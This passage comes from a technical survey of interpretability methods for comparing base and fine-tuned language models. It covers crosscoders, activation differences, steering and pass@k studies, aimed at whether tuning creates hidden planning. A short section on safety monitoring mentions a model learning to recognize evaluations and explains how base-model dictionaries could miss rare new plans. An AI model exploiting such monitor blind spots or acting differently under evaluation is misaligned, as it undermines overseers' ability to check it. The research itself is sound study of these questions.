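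None of the 15 features represents a later word, so the published results contain no planning feature that tuning created. The two closest to planning are one that tracks the answer length the user asked for and one that responds to requests for detail. They may help explain why Dong and colleagues could predict answer length more accurately from tuned models. But both represent something in the request, and Minder and colleagues did not test whether they cause the model to prepare for a particular ending.

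This does not rule out new planning features. The crosscoder covered only layer 13 of 26 and was trained on web pages and chats, in which few tokens would involve planning a rhyme. Its training also favours shared features, because they reduce the error for two models at once. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is learned in preference to a tuned-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Tuned-only features therefore have to be common or strong to be learned. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. A feature for "rabbit" at the end of a line would be rare and specific, so the crosscoder might miss it.

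The crosscoder also missed much of what makes the tuned model behave differently. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, made them more like the tuned model's and ran them through the tuned model's remaining layers. Substituting the tuned version of every feature removed 59% of the difference in predictions over whole answers and 78% over the first few words. Substituting only what the crosscoder had failed to rebuild removed slightly more of the difference over whole answers but much less over the first few words. The crosscoder therefore captures more of the difference at the start of an answer than later on, which is a serious gap for research on planning.

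Even when a feature is correctly labeled tuned-only, tuning may not have created it. Minder and colleagues say they cannot distinguish a feature that tuning created from an existing one that has become active on different texts. In planning, a tuned-only feature for "rabbit" could be a new representation or an old one that now becomes active a line earlier.

### Reading fine-tuning from unrelated text

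A simpler method skips the dictionary and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) calls its version the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

average difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

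They converted this difference into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt to repeat a token and records what the model writes. For one model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with food. The researchers also used the difference for steering. When they steered the baking model with it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

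The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that received the words and the steered answers was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

All these models had undergone narrow fine-tuning, in which every example shares a topic or purpose. The traces seem to come from overfitting to this shared content, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broad chat training. Instruction tuning covers so many topics that it is unlikely to leave an equally simple trace.

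The average would also hide most planning, because a plan for "rabbit" arises only where "rabbit" would fit. One could adapt the method by using couplets in place of unrelated text:

change in the rhyme signal = (tuned − base after "-ight" lines) − (tuned − base after other lines)

All the activations would come from the newline. If the result pointed in the same direction as the base model's own difference between "-ight" lines and other lines, tuning probably strengthened an existing signal. If it pointed in a different direction, tuning changed how the model represents the rhyme, and steering could test whether the new part affects the next line.

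### Dictionary comparisons in 2026

Recent dictionaries are better at finding small differences between models, but their developers have not used them to look for planning. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for this prediction and excluded the shared features from it. They also collected a set of answers, half from each model, and ran both models on all of them.

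The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. In all ten, it found features that changed the fine-tuned behaviour when used for steering. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in at most half of the cases, so one that finds no new planning feature may have missed it. Comparing two identical copies of a model produced no false positives. Every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, on a scale where 0.5 means equally present in both models.

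Kassem and colleagues also added the new features to the original models. One original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but affirmed it after the researchers added the feature for false baking facts. They take such results as evidence that the original models had the capability but did not normally use it.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. Steering adds the direction from outside, so it shows that the later layers can act on the direction, but not that the original model ever produces it. The results were also less clear for a model that had gained a preference for cats through fine-tuning. Adding its feature to the original model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Most of the original models were already instruction-tuned, so the study provides little evidence about what changes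 between a base model and an instruct model.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different architectures, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They reserved some features for each model and did not use these to reconstruct the other model's activations. They found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. On artificial data with known answers, their design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually also produced more false positives. Every design they tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so stopping a crosscoder's training early will tend to make two models look too similar.

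### A test for new planning features

Researchers could combine these methods into a direct test of whether tuning creates planning features. Nobody seems to have done this yet. A good place to start would be Qwen-3 8B on the arithmetic stories, where the tuned version is much better than the base version at writing "is" before "1". The test would have five steps:

1. Train a joint dictionary on both versions. Include many stories of this kind, some written by each model, and use several layers, because a plan may appear in only some of them.
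2. Measure its errors. Comparing two copies of the same model shows how often it reports differences that don't exist. To see what it misses, one could add an artificial direction to one copy's activations at a few positions and check how strong and common this has to be before the dictionary finds it.
3. Look for features that represent the later word and are active before the word leading up to it. Nainani and colleagues' future-token criterion would work here. Latent Scaling would then show which of these features are missing from the base model.
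4. Suppress and amplify each candidate in the tuned model. A planning feature should change the words in between as well as the later word, and amplifying it should make those words fit. Random features of the same strength would serve as a control.
5. Add the feature to the base model at the same position and see whether it has the same effect.

The third step should also examine features that the two models share. Planning features usually represent a word in any context, so a crosscoder will probably label the feature for "1" as shared even if only the tuned model activates it before the verb. The combined activity *f*ⱼ can't show this difference, because the crosscoder calculates it from both models. One would have to measure the feature separately in each model, using only the tokens just before the verb.

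| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No tuned-only feature for the later word, although the dictionary finds artificial ones of similar strength | Tuning probably did not add a planning direction in those layers |
| A tuned-only feature that doesn't affect the words in between | Tuning added a representation, but not a plan |
| A tuned-only feature that affects those words in both models | Tuning created the representation, and the base model could already act on it |
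| A tuned-only feature that affects those words only in the tuned model | Tuning probably built both the representation and the connections that use it |
| A shared feature that is active early only in the tuned model, and affects those words in both | Tuning made an existing representation available in time to use it |

A feature that works only in the tuned model would be the best evidence that tuning creates planning. But the feature might fail in the base model because the steering was too weak or because the two models represent the same thing in slightly different directions. Steering both models with a shared feature that is known to work would help rule out these explanations. The result in the last row would count as tuning creating planning under the strict causal definition, even though tuning had added no new feature.

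Crosscoders can compare more than two checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features across snapshots of a model during pretraining. Doing the same with Olmo 3, and continuing through midtraining, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, would show at which stage a planning feature first appears.

### Monitoring tuned models with base-model tools

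Developers already compare models this way to check for safety problems. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used such comparisons to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognize evaluations during training. Reusing a dictionary would take less compute than training a new one for every version of a model, and the transfer results suggest that this usually works for features the base model already had. If a base-model dictionary shows that a tuned model represents a dangerous word well before writing it, there is good reason to investigate, though only an intervention can show that the representation is part of a plan.

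Failing to find a plan in the dictionary is much weaker evidence that no plan exists. If tuning added a plan for a rare situation, that plan would be new and seldom active, so a base-model dictionary could easily miss it without any visible drop in average accuracy. A probe trained on the base model could miss it too, because it reads only directions that were informative in that model.

Since updating a dictionary takes so little data, it makes sense for developers to do it after each stage of post-training, using the tuned model's own answers. They could also measure reconstruction error separately where plans tend to form, such as at line breaks and on the tokens just before an answer. A large increase over the base model there would suggest that the dictionary is missing something, even if nobody yet knows what it represents.

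## Drawing tuned behaviour out of base models

Another way to judge how much tuning adds is to replace it with a much smaller change. If the base model then behaves like a tuned model, it must already have had most of what the behaviour needs, because such a small change can't have supplied much.

The strength of this argument depends on how much information the change carries. A rule that discourages repeated words carries very little. Copying a word from a tuned model's answer also looks like a small change, but the tuned model may have used a lot of computation to choose that word. Researchers have tried both kinds of change on base models, but they measured answer quality, not hidden planning.

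### Following instructions without instruction tuning

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried three substitutes for instruction tuning on two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. An AI judge compared the answers with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the answers were equally good. The unchanged base models won only 2.4% (Llama) and 4.7% (OLMo) of comparisons.

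They first trained the models on only the responses from LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with good responses. They replaced every instruction with empty text, so the models never saw which instruction a response answered. The win rates rose to 43.3% and 43.7%. The models must have learned in pretraining which responses suit which instructions.

The base Llama model assigned a higher probability to an instruction's real response than to the response for a randomly chosen other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model usually fails to write the right response because it assigns an even higher probability to other text, such as another question.

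The researchers then trained the models on a single narrow task:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

After training on only 571 poems, the Llama model could give a sensible prose answer to a question about how US states got their names. The models trained on chess were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game.

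The third substitute involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that add to or subtract from a token's score, and combined them with the base model's predictions:

new probability ∝ base model's probability × exp(sum of the rules' scores)

- The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed adjustment. For example, "<" gets −4, because the base model tends to repeat the formatting of the prompt.
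- Every token already used in the response gets −1.5, which multiplies its probability by about 0.22 before rescaling.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons. Removing any one of them lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. In a summary of *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt doubts that fine-tuned models learn these particular rules, but regards them as proof that some simple change is enough to produce instruction following.

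Of the three substitutes, the rules are the most useful for studying planning. They don't look ahead, and they change only the output probabilities, so the model's internal states for any given text stay the same. If the base model with these rules prepared for a rhyme when a user asked for a poem, the planning would have to come from pretraining. Nobody seems to have tried this.

A 24% win rate is still far below the 50% that would indicate parity. The judge preferred the instruction-tuned model's answers about three-quarters of the time, and the experiment doesn't show what made them better.

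### Steering a base model to reason

Reasoning models, also called thinking models, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Experiments on them can test whether tuning usually builds new abilities or mainly changes when a model uses old ones, although plans in the written reasoning aren't hidden planning.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, showed that some reasoning habits correspond to directions in a model's activations. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 chains of reasoning, for example as backtracking or expressing uncertainty. For each label, they subtracted the model's overall average activation from its average on the labelled sentences. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made it rarer. But the models had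 already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so the results don't concern base models.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026), the same group tried to make base models reason by steering them. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the reasoning into categories. They average a reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories, such as checking a result.
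2. Train a steering vector for each category. The base model reads text by the reasoning model. Wherever the two would write different next tokens, training adjusts the vector for the current category so that the base model predicts the reasoning model's token. A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector.
3. Decide when to steer. As the base model writes, the reasoning model reads along. If they agree on the next token, the base model writes it without steering.
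4. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks the category that is most active in the reasoning model, and the base model writes the next token with that category's vector added.

They call the combination a hybrid model and measure its success as

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

They tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two sets of harder problems from the MATH collection. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, and four by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs. The ninth was fine-tuned on reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning.

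| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | −9% |
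| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The average is 76% for reinforcement learning and about 8.5% for distillation. (The paper's abstract gives 11% for the distilled models, a figure that matches the table only if one includes the model trained both ways.)

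Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model already has, while distillation teaches new ones or substantially changes the old ones. This fits how the two methods work. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text, so it can only strengthen things it already sometimes does. A distilled model has to imitate a teacher that may reason quite differently.

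The best comparison is between the reinforcement-learning model and the distilled model that share Qwen2.5-32B as their base. The base model solved 61% of the MATH500 problems, and both tuned models solved more than 95%. Steering raised the base model to 82% with vectors from the reinforcement-learning model, but only to 66% with vectors from the distilled model. The vectors themselves matter. In tests on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, replacing them with random directions of the same length made the steered model worse than the base model. Choosing the category at random recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap between the base and tuned models.

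Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores for distillation may instead reflect a failure of their training to find good vectors, even where the base model had the ability. A distilled model has also picked up its teacher's style, so it probably differs from the base model on many words unrelated to reasoning. On Qwen2.5-32B, the hybrid steered about 23% of tokens for the distilled model and 12% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. A dozen or so vectors may be too few to cover all these differences.

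The hybrid also did less well on the harder problems with the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, recovering only about half of the gap. The rest of the gap may come from something that reinforcement learning added, or from details of timing that the method misses.

The hybrid has a more basic limitation as evidence about planning, because the tuned reasoning model decides when to step in and which kind of reasoning comes next. If it takes foresight to see that a calculation needs checking or that an approach will fail, the tuned model supplies it. The results suggest that the base model can carry out the steps of a plan, but they are not evidence that it could have made the plan.

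### Borrowing words from the tuned model

In a simpler experiment, the base model generates nearly every token and the tuned model supplies the rest. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no supervised fine-tuning first. They then used the base model to generate answers to 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and substituted the tuned model's token only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed.

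| Who writes the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, with the base model's own most likely token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the tuned model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Tuned model | 19.3% |

The tokens borrowed from the tuned model made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Starting every response with "Alright", as the tuned model habitually did, recovered 35% on its own. A fixed word carries no information about the problem, so this part of the improvement must rely on reasoning the base model could already do.

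The 4% figure may understate the tuned model's contribution. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the base model took about 250 tokens from the tuned model in each, and these could convey a lot about how to solve the problem. Some of them may also reflect the tuned model's planning of later steps. The third row of the table supports this concern, because the base model's own most likely tokens at the same places helped much less.

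### Base models as software agents

Agents have to plan over many steps while receiving feedback. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested whether base models could work as agents without fine-tuning. Their main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 software problems that a model solves by editing a code repository.

A base model can't normally follow an agent's system prompt, so the researchers presented the work as a log to continue. Each entry contained thinking, a command and the computer's response. They took the first three steps from a tuned model's run, checking that these did not reveal the solution. If the base model tried to submit before editing anything, or kept repeating a command, they gave it one hint.

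The best of the six base models they tested solved more than a third of the problems in a single attempt. For two of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5, Qin and colleagues also examined how the post-trained versions worked:

| Percentage of runs | Qwen base | Qwen tuned | MiMo base | MiMo tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
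| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

Both base models could edit code and test it in most runs. They were much worse at responding to a failed test and completing the task, and post-training improved these two abilities the most. MiMo's base version often kept exploring the repository without ever making an edit. This is roughly what we would expect if pretraining supplied the parts of the workflow and post-training made the model combine them reliably.

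However, the base and tuned versions worked under different conditions, and Qin and colleagues present the comparison only as a description. The tuned models used the standard agent software and received no opening steps from another model. The base models depended heavily on those steps. On a sample of 100 problems, removing the three opening steps lowered Qwen's success rate from 33% to 24% and MiMo's from 42% to 28%.

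The format of the log mattered even more. When the researchers wrote it entirely in JSON, a strict data format, Qwen's success rate on the same sample fell from 33% to 4%. That drop is larger than the gap between Qwen's base and tuned versions in the table. If the researchers had tried only JSON, they might have concluded that post-training creates nearly all of Qwen's ability as an agent. A format nobody has tried may work better still, in which case the base models' true ability is higher than the table suggests.

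### What many samples can reveal

A base model may be able to solve a problem but do so rarely. Researchers therefore often measure pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a *p* = 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If tuning only makes existing solutions more common, as the reweighting formula for reward training suggests, the tuned model should beat the base model when each gets one attempt (*k* = 1) and lose its lead as *k* grows. The lead should remain if tuning adds abilities.

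Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. On every mathematics benchmark they tried, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples.

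With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. There were 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved, but in less than 5% of attempts, and 24 of them had at least one properly reasoned solution. In a test on two AIME problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the tuned model's solutions. By contrast, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model at every *k*, which fits the difference that Venhoff and colleagues found.

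Work from 2026 has largely confirmed this for ordinary amounts of reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely token, solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

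Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from getting familiar kinds of problem right more often. On physics problems, Yang checked 121 cases that only the model trained by reinforcement learning had solved in eight attempts. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang generated the answers again. Of the rest, 9 differed only in the form of the answer, and 3 reflected a real difference in physics. But these starting models had already learned to write out their reasoning, mostly by distillation, so the study can't show how much all of post-training adds to a base model.

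The evidence that training can add new strategies comes from longer training and different tasks. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that the starting model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), those gains came on tasks that the starting model did badly, such as puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. *RL Grokking Recipe* also describes staged training that brought a model to a 100% success rate on one family of artificial programming tasks. Yang's 20 models included a later version of ProRL. On the physics problems, at the length limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing within the limit, which suggests that any new strategies it learned did not carry over to physics.

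The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Afterwards, the models solved more GSM8K problems both in one attempt and within 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made success more frequent on problems the model could already solve. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show whether reinforcement learning let the models solve new problems, since the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

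Some of the best evidence that training can add new abilities comes from agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. On one category of tasks, the starting model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% to 33.5%), but the trained model was 4 points ahead with 64. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen. That starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, had probably already been post-trained.

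But pass@*k* can underestimate a base model on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,024 attempts and has a 6% chance of succeeding within 64. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model will complete the task 11% of the time and almost certainly succeed within 64 attempts. This would look like a new ability, although the base model could already do every step.

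Pass@20 can also overestimate a base model's planning. In the arithmetic stories, the base Qwen-3 models usually wrote "are" before "1". Suppose such a model writes "is" in 1 of 20 samples. Its internal state just before the verb is the same in all 20, so it can't have planned in the successful sample and improvised in the others; it just happened to draw the less likely word. Pass@20 would count this as a success, but that wouldn't show whether the number had influenced the verb.

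The dispute therefore matters less for planning than it might seem. When a base model succeeds in one sample out of hundreds, finding out whether it planned that success still requires examining its internal states. This would be possible with longer answers, because both the samples and the model's states differ early on. Researchers could collect the rare successes, suppress the early representation of a later step, and see whether the steps leading up to it change.

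### Instruction data in pretraining

Some base models, such as Olmo 3, learned from instructions and written-out reasoning as well as ordinary text. A tiny change to such a model might bring out an ability it learned from the same kind of examples post-training uses. The ability would still predate post-training, but it would be weak evidence that next-token prediction on ordinary text produces that ability.

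Qin and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-parameter model at several points in a five-stage pretraining process. The first stage used general text. The second added question-answer pairs and instruction data, and the share of the model's turns that the agent software could read rose from 89% to 99%. Even so, the model solved only 10% of the SWE-bench problems in one attempt.

The third stage added records of agents at work, and the success rate rose to 27%. The model edited and tested code more often and got stuck in loops less. In the same stage, the developers lengthened the training sequences from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the records may not explain all of the improvement. By the end of the fifth stage, the success rate was 31%. Anyone who received only the final checkpoint would call it a base model and might think it had become a capable agent from training on web text alone.

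The one-word prompt in the study by Zhang and colleagues raises a similar suspicion. They cite 2026 work by Wang and others that describes "Alright" as an opening from Qwen3's training data. If Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on many chains of reasoning that start this way, the word might help by leading the model to continue in the same way. That would explain why one word has such a large effect, and it would make the result weaker evidence that reasoning comes from ordinary text.

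Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo-7B-Feb2024 to check for this problem, because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining. Training on responses alone worked as well on OLMo as on Llama-2-7B, for which there is no such assurance. A base model can therefore learn which responses suit which instructions without deliberately added instruction data, though ordinary web text does contain many questions with answers.

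The objection is probably weaker for the kinds of hidden planning that researchers have studied most. Poems and the choice between "a" and "an" are common in ordinary text, so a base model hardly needs instruction data to learn about them. The objection is stronger for the arithmetic stories and for programming exercises, which resemble the problems that developers often add late in pretraining. If a base model plans on these tasks, the added data may be the reason.

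The Allen Institute has released Olmo 3's checkpoints and training data, so researchers could test this directly by running the regeneration test for rhymes, or the verb test, on the checkpoints from before and after midtraining. If the model planned equally well at both points, it would have learned to plan without the added instructions. If it improved, the cause could be the instructions and reasoning traces or the mathematics and code in the midtraining data. To separate these causes, researchers could continue training two copies of the earlier checkpoint, one on the full midtraining data and the other on the same amount of data without the instructions and reasoning traces.
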